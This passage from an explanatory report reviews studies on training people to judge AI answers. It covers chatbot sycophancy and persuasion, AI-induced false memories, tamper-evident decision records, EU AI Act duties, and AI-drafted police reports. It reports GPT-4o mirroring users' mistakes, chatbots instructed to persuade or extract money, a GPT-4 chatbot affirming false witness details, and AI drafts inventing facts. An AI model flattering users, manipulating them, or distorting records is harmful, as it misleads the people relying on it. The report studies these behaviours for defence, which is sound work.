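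The evidence that the workshop students were better at spotting incomplete prompts is weaker. They accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the untrained group, but they also accepted fewer of the complete ones (74.4% compared with 79.2%). Average d′ was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.15). Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped students act on their doubts. In the untrained group, students who replaced a complete prompt with their own scored about four points lower on those problems than when they accepted it. The workshop students showed no such drop.

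The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the two groups may have differed in ability from the start. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop did not cover checking facts against external sources, the skill that matters most to someone who has to rely on an answer at work.

Training can also change what the AI writes. Language models tend to agree with their users, a fault called sycophancy. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) taught people to work around it. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their usefulness for survival in an emergency, discussed each ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final ranking. They did this twice before the training and twice after it. In the training, everyone watched a short video on AI literacy that mentioned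 sycophancy. Then 28 people learned general rules for writing prompts, and 32 learned to leave their own assumptions out of the prompt and to ask for criticism and supporting evidence.

The special training did not significantly improve the final rankings or reduce the share of people's mistakes that reappeared in the AI's advice. It did make GPT-4o less likely to place an item in exactly the same wrong position as the user had (the odds fell by about 74% relative to the other group). But by a related measure, the specially trained group had started out with more mirroring, so part of the drop may be a return to normal. Both groups had heard about sycophancy in the first video, so the experiment can't show that video's effect.

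Even so, it suggests that someone who writes down an answer before consulting a chatbot, as the previous section recommends, should keep that answer out of the chat until the chatbot has replied. People whose first rankings were worse received worse advice from GPT-4o.

### Warnings and resistance to persuasion

Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau tested the shortest form of training, a warning, in two experiments. People classified images with help from an AI whose advice got worse as the task went on. Calls for scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to make it worse, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a report from TRR 318, the research centre where Peters and Scharlau work.

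Warnings seem to work much better when the aim is to help people resist persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Participants gave their opinion on a political question, talked to a chatbot instructed to change it, and then gave their opinion again. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 and covered housing, and the second used Grok 4.5 and covered 15 topics. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can make honest mistakes, follow instructions to persuade, and may present information selectively.

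The warnings cut the change in opinion by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%). This was a small effect, about two points on the 100-point opinion scale in a separate pooled analysis. People who also learned which side the chatbot would argue for did not resist persuasion significantly more than those who read only the general warning. General trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which was not significant.

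That last result is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how well people tell true claims from false ones, because the questions had no right answers. The warning was also accurate in every conversation, because every chatbot had been instructed to persuade. Most chatbot answers to factual questions come from systems without such instructions, and there the same warning might make people doubt good answers. Orchinik and Rand say the effect may differ for factual beliefs. They measured opinions straight after the conversation, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

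Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested LLMimic, a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate model answers and choose the response that would earn the higher reward, with feedback after each choice. In December 2025, 274 Americans either took the tutorial or watched a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money out of them for no stated cause, or steered them towards a "featured" hotel.

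The tutorial lowered the odds of giving in by 42%, with a wide interval (4% to 65%). The share of people giving in falls by less than the odds. For example, if half of those who watched the video had given in, about 37% of those who took the tutorial would have.

In this result, resisting a charity counts as a success, just as resisting a swindler does. Fan and colleagues note that among the people who paid, those with the tutorial gave more to the charity ($71.81 on average against $62.54) and less to the swindler ($43.18 against $60.82). But the groups were no longer random once they were limited to people who paid, so these averages are weak evidence that the tutorial made people selective. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts after the tutorial and after the video.

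### What misinformation research adds

Researchers who study false news have faced the same problem for longer. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and notes that media-literacy tips have made people more sceptical in general. Results are mixed for "inoculation", which teaches people to recognise manipulation techniques. A reanalysis of inoculation games found that they made people more sceptical but no better at telling true news from false, while a later meta-analysis did find an improvement in this ability.

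Guo and colleagues wanted to avoid general scepticism. They used GPT-4o to identify the persuasion techniques in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined, and sorted them into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority, fear or conspiracy. They then randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five conditions. One of these, the full briefing, described the techniques, let people practise identifying them on three claims with feedback, and reminded them that a persuasive technique doesn't make a claim false. Everyone rated the believability of seven true and 13 false claims on a seven-point scale.

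The briefing did not make people cynical, but its benefit is uncertain. Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups. With the full briefing, the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider than with no briefing, which was not significant (p = 0.39). On claims about unfamiliar subjects, the gap was 0.42 points wider (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80), but people reported how familiar a subject was only after the briefing, which could have affected their reports. In the groups that learned the techniques, 85% of people finished, compared with 92% in the other groups.

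Although GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, the lesson applies only partly to chatbot answers. An invented refund rule, for example, doesn't appeal to fear or conspiracy. Borrowed authority is more relevant, because a chatbot may support a false claim with an invented reference. Even then, looking up the reference is a better test than noticing the technique.

#### Training on images

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), 32 US government intelligence analysts judged whether 40 images were photographs or AI-generated, spent 30 minutes with an expert who showed them typical flaws in AI images, and then judged 40 more. Half saw image set A before the training and set B after it, and the others saw the sets in the opposite order.

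According to the abstract, accuracy rose by 9 percentage points overall and by 14.2 points on real photographs. The published regression doesn't support these figures. Accuracy rose by about one point among the analysts who saw set A first and by about ten points among those who saw set B first. The 9 is the difference between those two gains, and it mostly reflects how much easier set A was. The effect of the training is their average, about 5.5 points. The same correction gives a gain of about 3 points on real photographs and 8 on AI images, whereas the abstract describes a larger gain on real photographs.

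In a separate analysis that averaged the two orders correctly, Kamali and colleagues found that d′ rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), with no significant change in the tendency to call images fake. The training therefore seems to have modestly improved people's ability to tell real images from fake ones, and accuracy on real photographs at least didn't fall.

Other image training has had worse side effects. Kamali and colleagues describe a study by Chen and colleagues in which training raised accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by five. If five images in 100 were fake, people with that training would catch about one more fake but wrongly reject about five more real photographs. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested five kinds of short lesson on 1,200 Americans.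 They report that the lessons improved recognition of AI images by up to 13 points without reducing trust in real ones.

Training people to spot fake images involves showing them signs such as waxy skin or a floating chair. A wrong sentence about a refund rule may have no such sign, so practice at examining the text alone may not help. Newer image generators may also stop making the flaws that analysts learned to spot.

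Labels that say "AI-generated" apply even less well to chatbot answers. Fan and colleagues cite studies in which labelling messages this way did not reliably make them less persuasive. On a chatbot, the label would apply to every answer, so it couldn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### What the better programmes have in common

Most of the programmes with better results had people practise, and several gave feedback, whereas Puppart and Aru's students only read. For chatbot answers, we can only infer that practice made the difference, because none of these studies compared groups taught the same material with and without practice. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment comes closest to testing this. Payment and feedback together raised d′ from about 0.3 to 1.2, calculated from the group averages, but people received the feedback during the task, not in an earlier course.

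Studies of images offer more direct comparisons. Kamali and colleagues cite a finding that written checklists, without examples or feedback, produced no significant improvement. They also report that pointing out the typical flaws worked best in the experiment by Geissler and colleagues. This suggests that feedback isn't enough unless people also know what to look for.

Good programmes may also need to show people true material that looks suspicious. The analysts' training included seven real photographs with flaws unrelated to AI, such as compression marks, so that analysts wouldn't treat every flaw as proof of a fake. Guo and colleagues included their reminder for the same reason. When they tested training without it, only an AI model showed the expected harm. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, rated true claims as less believable when taught the techniques without the reminder.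 People's belief in true claims did not fall with or without the reminder, so the value of true examples for human learners is still an inference.

Teaching specific skills has slightly better support than giving general advice to be careful. In the playbook experiment, people who were only prompted to consider whether claims were accurate did no better than people with no briefing. The full briefing beat this prompt by 0.35 points on unfamiliar claims, but the comparison was exploratory and the result was borderline significant (p = 0.05). Calls for distrust also failed in Peters and Scharlau's experiments. In the chatbot studies, the benefit of specific skills is inferred from comparing different programmes.

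Training also has to teach people an effective way to check claims. Kamali and colleagues cite a study in which searching online to check false news could make people believe it more, so telling staff to "look it up" is not enough. They need to practise finding a reliable source and the passage in it that supports or contradicts the claim.

Almost all of these results come from tests given on the same day as the training or, for the French students, two days later. Testing so soon makes any programme look better if people later forget what they learned. For example, Kamali and colleagues report that Facebook's tips for spotting false news improved Americans' judgement at first, but that the effect did not last. How quickly training on chatbot answers wears off is unknown.

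### How to test a course

Asking people whether they learned something is a poor test of whether they did. Puppart and Aru's students felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT after reading the full text, but their decisions were no better. In the French workshop study, students' descriptions of their own attitudes and habits did not predict how they handled the chatbot. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes research in which people who considered themselves more AI-literate were more overconfident about work they had done with ChatGPT.

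An employer can directly measure how well staff tell right AI answers from wrong ones. It collects 40 right and 40 wrong answers from its own work and splits them into two sets, each with 20 right and 20 wrong. Half of the staff judge set A before the course and set B afterwards, and the other half do the reverse. For each person, the employer counts the wrong answers rejected and the right answers rejected, and uses these counts to calculate d′, the measure of this ability, before and after the course. It then averages the gains of the two halves. Staff should be able to open sources during the test if they can do so at work.

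A person who rejects all 20 wrong answers would have an infinite d′. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of answers, which turns 20 out of 20 into 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%.

One person's result is too imprecise to grade them on. With rejection rates of 50% and 20%, a test of this size measures d′ only to within about 0.8 either way. Testing a group of 30 measures their average change to within about 0.2, or somewhat less precisely if the course helps some people much more than others. People may improve just from taking the test twice, so a few colleagues should take both tests before attending the course. Repeating the test some weeks later would show whether the effect lasts. Geissler and colleagues scheduled a retest after two weeks.

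Half of the test answers are wrong, so people may reject more answers than they would at work. The organisation should convert the result to its own error rate before deciding whether the course is worthwhile. If *H* rises from 50% to 70% while *F* stays at 20%, d′ rises from 0.84 to 1.37. If 10 answers in 100 are wrong, staff would then catch two more errors and reject no more right answers than before.

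### What EU law asks for

Article 4 is one of two provisions on this subject in the European Union's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, it required companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The measures had to take account of people's knowledge and experience and how they would use the system. The article applied from February 2025 and covered ordinary chatbots as well as riskier systems, but it set no test or minimum hours of training.

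In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with a requirement that the Commission and national governments encourage AI literacy. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. Guidance from before that date describes the old version, so an employer who needs to know what remains of its duty should read Article 4 in the amended Act.

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, which include many AI tools for recruitment and credit scoring. Suppliers must provide these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and decide not to follow it. Under Article 26, organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amendments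 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment tools, and the later one applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Making people aware of automation bias is a modest goal for training. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* concludes from the 400-person experiment with disclaimers that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse when the advice was wrong. An attendance list shows only that staff took a course, so an auditor who wants to know whether they can oversee the system should ask how often they reject wrong answers and how often they reject right ones.

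## Keeping a record of decisions that the AI did not write

Checking sources works when somebody has published the answer. No guidebook or fare rule explains why a company chose one supplier over another last year. Those reasons survive only in people's memories and in records made at the time, and AI software now often writes those records.

Suppose an AI note-taker gets the reason for a decision wrong in the minutes. An AI assistant later repeats the mistake in a summary of the file, then uses both documents to answer questions about the decision. The minutes, the summary and the answers will agree, but they amount to one piece of evidence, because the summary and the answers are both based on the minutes.

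Repetition may also make the error more convincing. *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility* reports two experiments on false details about a witnessed event. In three of four comparisons, repeating a false detail made witnesses more suggestible, while the number of people who supplied it made no difference. The experiments did not involve AI-written text, but an error is also repeated when it appears in the minutes, the summary and a chat answer.

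### What to write down, and when

A decision record is an independent record that the people making a decision write themselves, in stages. Suppose a company runs 12 care homes and wants to hire a firm to maintain their boilers for three years. Alder bids £62,000 a year, including spare parts, and promises an engineer within four hours, day or night. Birch bids £55,000 a year without parts. The operations director will decide after a meeting with the finance manager and two home managers, and she uses an AI assistant to compare the bids.

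| When | What to record | The director's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Before consulting the AI | What she knows, her provisional view and how sure she is | Birch is £7,000 a year cheaper. Leaning towards Birch, 60% sure. Would switch if Birch can't reach a home the same night. |
| While using the AI | The exact question and the whole answer, with the tool, version and time | Asked how the bids compare. The saved answer says that both firms offer 24-hour emergency cover. |
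| While checking | Each source she opened and the passage she relied on | Birch's bid, page 9: staff answer the emergency line at all hours, but engineers come the next working day. |
| At the decision | The decision, the reasons, who made it and who disagreed | Alder. With Birch, residents could spend a winter night without heating. The parts are worth about £2,000 a year and would not have justified the higher price. My decision. The finance manager preferred Birch plus portable heaters. |

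The first entry shows what the director thought before the AI could influence her. The first and third entries together show that she changed her mind because of page 9 of Birch's bid, which the AI had described misleadingly. The finance manager should write or initial the sentence about his objection, because the director might tone it down.

If the director leaves the first entry until after the meeting, she has to remember which thoughts were her own. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) found that people often misremember this after using a chatbot. In the study, 184 people thought of solutions to eight problems and wrote a sentence about each, with a chatbot's help on some of the work. A week later, they correctly recalled where an idea came from 92.4% of the time if they had used no AI for the idea or its sentence, but only 37.7% to 79.3% of the time if they had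 used the chatbot for either. They were least accurate when the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence themselves. They also overestimated how well they had done. A director who reconstructs her "provisional view" a week later could therefore write down the AI's view, believing it was her own.

### When a later summary gets the reason wrong

At the care-home company, the managers spent ten minutes of the meeting on spare parts and two on response times. According to the AI note-taker's minutes, they preferred Alder because its price included parts. Nobody corrected the minutes. The company deleted the recording after 30 days, and an AI summary of the file repeated the reason given in the minutes.

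Fourteen months later, Alder offers to cut its price by £9,000 a year if its engineers can come the next working day instead of within four hours. A new operations director asks the AI assistant why the company chose Alder, and it replies that the included parts were the deciding factor. The new offer still includes parts, so it looks like an easy saving.

Checking the bids would not expose the mistake, because Alder did include parts and Birch did not, which fits the AI's explanation. In the decision record, however, the person who made the decision gave the response time as her reason and wrote that the parts would not have been enough. The record deserves more weight than the three AI-written texts because she wrote it that day and a colleague who disagreed with her initialled it.

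The new director knows why the company paid more for Alder. She may still accept the offer if she agrees with the finance manager that portable heaters would keep residents safe overnight. But she will consider the heating when she decides, which the AI's answer gave her no reason to do.

The company could have caught the error much earlier by comparing the reason in the minutes with the one in the decision record when the minutes arrived. The check would have taken a minute, and everyone still remembered the meeting and the recording still existed.

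### Why people should write before reading the AI's account

Reading a false account can change what a witness remembers. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery. Three quarters of them then answered 25 questions about it, and the rest answered none. Five of the questions implied something false. For example, one asked about a camera near where the robbers left their car, although the robbers had come on foot.

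One group answered in a written survey, and another typed answers to a chatbot that followed a script. A third group used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and commented on each answer. When people accepted a false detail, this chatbot told them they were right and often elaborated on the detail. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people later reported as true.

| After the video | Same session (%) | A week later (%) |
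|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8 | 20.4 |
| Written survey | 21.6 | 29.2 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4 | 36.8 |

In the same session, people who had used the GPT-4 chatbot reported over three times as many false details as those who had answered no questions. The two chatbots asked the same questions, so the ten-point gap between their groups (p = 0.04) is the best estimate of what GPT-4's comments added. A week later, the group that had answered no questions reported almost as many false details as the survey group had at first. The first memory test may have contributed to that increase, because it also asked about the false details.

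The 36.4% figure means that people accepted an average of 1.82 of the five false details, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of users. Chan and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to confirm the errors, so the experiment shows how a misleading chatbot can affect memory, but not how often ordinary AI-written minutes do so.

The same research group then tested written summaries as well as chat in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 180 people read a news-style article. Some then read an honest or misleading AI summary of it, and others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories. According to the abstract, the misleading summary also increased them, but Hedrih reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*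 (2026) that this increase could have been due to chance. Each condition had only 36 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. This uncertainty matters for minutes because people usually read them rather than discuss them with a chatbot.

Neither chatbot experiment appears to have been independently replicated. The underlying effect, in which misleading information changes what witnesses report, has better support. *The misinformation effect* (2026) repeated a 1978 experiment that did not involve AI and found a robust effect, though part of it came from participants responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted.

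A chatbot that avoids leading questions can help people remember. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025) tested 90 mock witnesses, some of whom gave a short account ten minutes after the event. In an interview a week later, those who had given it to a chatbot recalled an average of 57 correct details, compared with 52 for those who had given it to a person and 38 for those who had given no early account. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* questioned 78 children about a video. ChatGPT's questions, which a researcher read out, drew less false information overall than human interviewers' questions, mainly because ChatGPT asked fewer questions.

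The evidence is less clear on whether an early account also protects memory against later misinformation. *Protecting Against Misleading Post-event Information with a Self-Administered Interview* (Gabbert, Hope and colleagues, 2012) reports two experiments in which people who wrote a structured account straight away were more resistant to false details they met later. *The Efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview in Minimising the Misinformation Effect* (Bird, Wiener and Attard-Johnson, 2024) reports an experiment with 141 people that used the same kind of account and found no protection.

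Timing may explain some of the disagreement. In *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility*, Thomas, Gordon and colleagues (2017) had some people answer questions about a television episode before reading a misleading synopsis. When tested immediately after the synopsis, these people gave the false answer 34% of the time, compared with 23% for those who had not answered questions first. The early questions may have drawn attention to the details that the synopsis got wrong. When the test came 48 hours later, the early questions reduced errors.

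The case for writing first doesn't depend on settling this. Even if the director's memory drifts towards the AI's version, the note she wrote before reading it stays the same, and she can compare the two.

### What to keep, and for how long

The director should save the AI's question and answer in full as a file, because a link to the chat stops working if someone deletes the conversation. She should also save a copy of any web passage she relied on, since the page may change, and keep the unedited originals of photographs. In an experiment the MIT Media Lab describes, people who saw AI-generated videos based on AI-edited pictures had about twice as many false recollections as those who saw the unedited pictures.

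National archives have begun to say which AI material public bodies must keep. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* tells agencies to keep AI outputs that they rely on for decisions. Agencies can usually discard prompts, but may need to keep them for an important record to show how the AI produced its text. If a risk assessment shows that an agency needs to keep its prompts and it can't, it may have to reconsider using AI for the task. When staff file an AI transcript without reviewing it, the title or notes should say that it is AI-generated and unconfirmed. That label would have warned the new operations director about the minutes.

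The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) sent agencies its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) on 21 August. According to NARA, an AI meeting summary is likely to be a federal record if staff circulate it or use it as the official account of the meeting. A prompt is likely to be a record if it is saved in an agency system and staff share it or use it for official purposes. Notes that an employee keeps only as a personal reminder are usually not records.

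The guidance also covers "intermediary" records, which staff use to create a later record and may destroy once the later one exists. If a transcript counts as intermediary, an agency could destroy it as soon as the AI has turned it into minutes, before anyone has checked the minutes. The Australian guidance gives a safer example, in which agencies may discard draft AI transcripts of routine, low-level meetings after the formal minutes have been accepted and filed. For an important decision, it makes sense to keep the recording until somebody has compared the minutes with the decision record. An AI transcript is a poorer substitute for the recording because it may contain transcription errors.

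There is no standard retention period. Washington State Archives' *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024) tells state and local agencies that the period depends on a record's content and function, not its format. A sensible rule for a private company is to keep the decision record for as long as someone could act on the decision or challenge it. In England, a company can generally be sued over a broken contract for six years after the breach, so the care-home company should keep the record of its three-year contract for about nine years. The next section covers police drafts, which raise separate questions.

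### Protecting the record against changes

A decision record can only settle a dispute if people trust that nobody has rewritten it. The first protection is to have someone outside the team hold a copy. A small company, for example, can email each record to its outside accountant the day it is written. The AI assistant should not have permission to edit either copy, since agents with access to files can alter them, as a later section describes.

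Append-only storage lets people add entries but blocks changes and deletions. To correct a mistake, the director adds a new entry that refers to the old one. Ohio State University Libraries' *Trustworthy Electronic Records* likewise advises labeling anything added to a completed record as an addition. But an administrator may be able to turn the protection off, so it helps to have a way to detect changes too.

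A hash chain provides one. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces a code of 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

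$$h(i)=\text{hash}(\text{entry}(i),\,h(i-1))$$

You can check a toy version by hand. The hash starts at zero, and each step multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits. Suppose the company records four numbers, and somebody later changes Alder's price from 62 to 52 to make the choice look cheaper.

| Entry | Original value | Original hash | Altered value | New hash |
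|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's price (£ thousands) | 62 | 062 | 52 | 052 |
| Birch's price (£ thousands) | 55 | 489 | 55 | 419 |
| Alder's response time (hours) | 4 | 427 | 4 | 937 |
| People in favour of Alder | 3 | 992 | 3 | 562 |

Only one value has changed, but all four hashes are different. If the forger leaves the old hashes in place, anyone who recalculates them will see that they don't match the entries. A more careful forger would replace all four hashes, and the chain would look consistent again.

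For this reason, the company must give the latest hash to someone else, such as its accountant. If the accountant received 992 on the day of the decision and the chain now ends in 562, the chain has changed. The accountant needs only the hash and can't read the entries from it. Each hash protects the entries up to that point, so if the company sends one every Friday, someone could change Monday's entry undetected for four days.

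The toy function is much too weak for real use because the forger could also change Birch's price to 125, which would bring the second hash back to 489 and restore every later one. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a replacement entry with SHA-256. A chain can't recover the original text, so the company still needs the accountant's copy.

None of these protections makes an entry true. If the director had written a false reason, the chain would have preserved it just as well as a true one. It would also have preserved the AI's mistaken minutes.

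### What makes a record reliable

Standards Australia's *AS ISO 15489.1:2017* (2017), the Australian edition of the international standard for managing records, lists four characteristics of an authoritative record: authenticity, reliability, integrity and useability. An authentic record comes from the person and date it names. A reliable record gives a full and accurate account, and a record with integrity is complete and unaltered. A useable record is one that people can find, open and understand.

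The care-home company's minutes had three of the four characteristics. The note-taker produced them on the date shown, nobody changed them, and everyone could find them. But they were unreliable because they gave the wrong reason. Software can do a lot to secure the other three characteristics, but somebody who knows what happened has to check that the content is reliable.

The NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and recordkeeping* says that full and accurate records must include who created them, when and why. The label on the care-home minutes should have named the note-taking software as their creator, and also named anyone who had checked its work.

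### What the EU's logging rules cover

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires a different kind of record, an automatic log of events that high-risk AI systems must keep throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on sale, and oversee it in use. Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and the organisations using these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

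The July 2026 amendments, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed these duties and the other high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*). *EU AI Act Article 12 Delay* (2026), a developer's blog post, says that only the deadlines change and the logging requirements stay the same. The post dates from May, before Parliament had adopted the amendments, so an organisation that has to comply should check the final text.

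These logs would not have helped the care-home company. Choosing a boiler firm is not one of the Act's high-risk uses, and six months is less than half the time that passed before Alder made its offer. Even a complete log would show only what the director asked the AI and what it replied, not her reason for choosing Alder, which was to keep residents warm overnight.

### Objections to keeping decision records

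None of the experiments described here tested decision records, so they don't show whether keeping them makes people accept fewer wrong AI answers. There is some reason to doubt it, because people in the 400-person experiment with disclaimers often followed bad advice even after committing to their own answer. A trial could randomly assign teams to keep records or not, plant errors in the AI's advice and later summaries, and count how many errors each group accepted. Until someone runs such a trial, the reason to keep decision records is that they preserve evidence.

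They also take time. The 20 minutes the director spends on hers might cost the company £15. Suppose 3% of such decisions are later misreported in a way that would cost £5,000, and a record would prevent the loss 80% of the time. Each record then saves £120 on average. If a mistake would cost only £200, the average saving is £4.80, which is less than the cost of the record. Decision records therefore suit the upper two levels of checking described earlier, where someone will act on a particular claim or an error would be very costly.

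Privacy is a stronger objection to recordings than to decision records. A recording of a meeting about boilers may also capture remarks about a resident's health, whereas a decision record needs only a few sentences. The National Archives of Australia tells agencies to make sure participants have consented before an AI assistant records a meeting.

An append-only chain can make it harder to delete personal information. The company can store each document outside the chain and put only its hash in the entry. The chain then stays intact if the company later has to delete the document. Someone might still guess a short text, such as a name, by hashing likely candidates until one matches. To prevent this, the company can add a long random string to each document before hashing it, and delete the string along with the document.

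Lawyers may worry about who will read the record. In Washington State, King County (2026) tells its staff that using generative AI on county business creates public records, which the public can request. Private companies face a similar risk in lawsuits, where each side may have to hand over relevant documents. RIMPA's *Why It's Time to Preserve Generative AI Prompts and Outputs* (2025), from an association of records managers, warns that these may include AI prompts and outputs. People who expect an opponent to read their notes may leave their doubts out of them.

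Keeping no decision record doesn't remove this risk, because the AI conversation may survive without the director's reasons to explain it. Confidential legal advice should go in a separate file. Once a lawsuit looks likely, staff should ask a lawyer before deleting anything.

People may also write records to look good. A manager who has already accepted the AI's answer can invent a provisional view that matches it, and a later reader learns nothing from an entry like "we considered all the options". Asking writers to give a percentage and say what would change their minds makes vague entries easier to spot. An auditor can check whether the first entry came before the AI was consulted by comparing its time with that of the first question in the AI tool's log.

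An auditor can also count how often the provisional view matches the AI's answer. Suppose a manager choosing between two options is right 80% of the time without help, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They should then agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of decisions, or about 37 out of 50. Some cases are hard for both, which would raise the figure. But if all 50 match, the auditor should ask whether the manager wrote the provisional view after reading the AI's answer.

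## When AI drafts an official record of events

The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* explains that a police report is often the only written record of an arrest or a car crash, and that officers who testify months or years later usually rely on it for the details. The report serves the same purpose as the director's notes on the boiler contract. Some police departments now let AI write the first draft. According to EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group), the most popular tool for this is Draft One. Its maker, Axon, is also the largest supplier of body cameras to US police.

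The body-camera recording is an independent record of events, but an AI-drafted report is not, even after an officer has corrected and signed it. If a dispute arises, someone has to be able to compare the two and find out where each sentence of the report came from.

### From the camera to the courtroom

In an invented example, an officer answers a call from a shop, where a guard tells her that a customer "went for" him. The customer has a bleeding lip and is backing away with his palms raised. The customer says "yeah, yeah" while the officer repeats the guard's story to him.

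The camera records all of this, but Draft One works only from the audio. Nobody mentions the bleeding lip or the raised palms, so the AI has no information about them. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) acknowledges the problem and advises officers to describe aloud what they see. This fills some gaps, but it gives the AI the officer's interpretation. If she says "he's squaring up to me" while the man is backing away, only someone who watches the video will learn she was wrong.

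Software transcribes the recording, and the officer can ask for a draft five minutes after she stops filming. Transcription is less reliable for people who have accents or speak African-American Vernacular, according to the Federation of American Scientists' memo. It also picks up background noise. In Utah, a film was playing during an incident that an officer recorded, and the AI reportedly wrote that the officer had turned into a frog. That error is easy to catch, but a line of film dialogue about a gun could look like part of the incident. Draft One supports only English, so Axon asks officers who can translate to do so aloud. The draft then depends on the officer's translation, though the recording keeps the original words.

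Before the AI writes anything, the officer enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether she made an arrest. She can also type or dictate extra details. If her department allows it, she can skip the recording and have the AI write from her notes alone. Axon doesn't store these notes, and its log shows only that she provided some. If the draft says that the customer raised his fist, but nobody mentions a fist on the recording, a reader can't tell from the draft whether the AI made this up or the officer entered it.

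Next, the AI turns the transcript and notes into a narrative. Twenty minutes of steady conversation is about 3,000 words, and a standard draft is 300 to 500, so the AI leaves most of it out and can make false connections between the parts it keeps. According to the Federation of American Scientists, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested three kinds of AI on police reports in 2025. In one assault case, the input included the fact that the victim had not gone to a medical facility, but not the reason. The AI wrote that the victim had refused to go.

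EFF raises a similar worry about people who say "yeah" just to show they are listening. In the shop, the AI might write that the customer agreed he had gone for the guard. When Draft One lacks a piece of information, it sometimes leaves a bracketed prompt that the officer must deal with before submitting the report, but a false sentence that reads well has no such prompt.

Officers are supposed to correct the draft against the recording, but some may not be able to watch it. When a department creates a new user role in Axon's system, the default setting lets people in that role read transcripts and use Draft One but not view the video. If the department keeps that default, officers could be checking reports without seeing gestures such as a customer's raised palms.

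When the Carnegie Mellon team asked experienced officers to correct reports that contained invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order, the officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The memo does not report what share of the errors they caught. The officers had no training in editing AI text, so a department that trains its staff may do better.

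Departments can turn on two safeguards against officers who submit drafts unread. One adds absurd sentences, such as a claim that a spy network consisted of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. These sentences are a weak form of seeded error because the officer can spot them without checking the recording. The other safeguard requires the officer to change a minimum share of the words, set between 10% and 40%. Moving or deleting words counts, so an officer with a 400-word draft can meet a 10% minimum by moving a 40-word paragraph. An officer with an accurate draft would have to make unnecessary changes.

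Finally, the officer types her name under a statement. In the default version, she confirms that she has reviewed the report in detail and that it accurately represents her recollection. As an earlier section explained, a signature is weak evidence of careful reading, and by now the AI's version may have altered what she remembers. She could write her own short account before reading it, but that would take some of the time the software is supposed to save. Officers who paste the text into another company's records system can copy up to half of the draft, 250 characters at a time, before Draft One asks for a signature.

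Prosecutors then use the report to decide on charges, often without anyone comparing it with the recording. In *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*, the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson points out that the US criminal justice system relies on plea bargains in more than 95% of cases. If the shop case did go to trial, the customer's lawyer could play the video and ask the officer why her report describes a confession.

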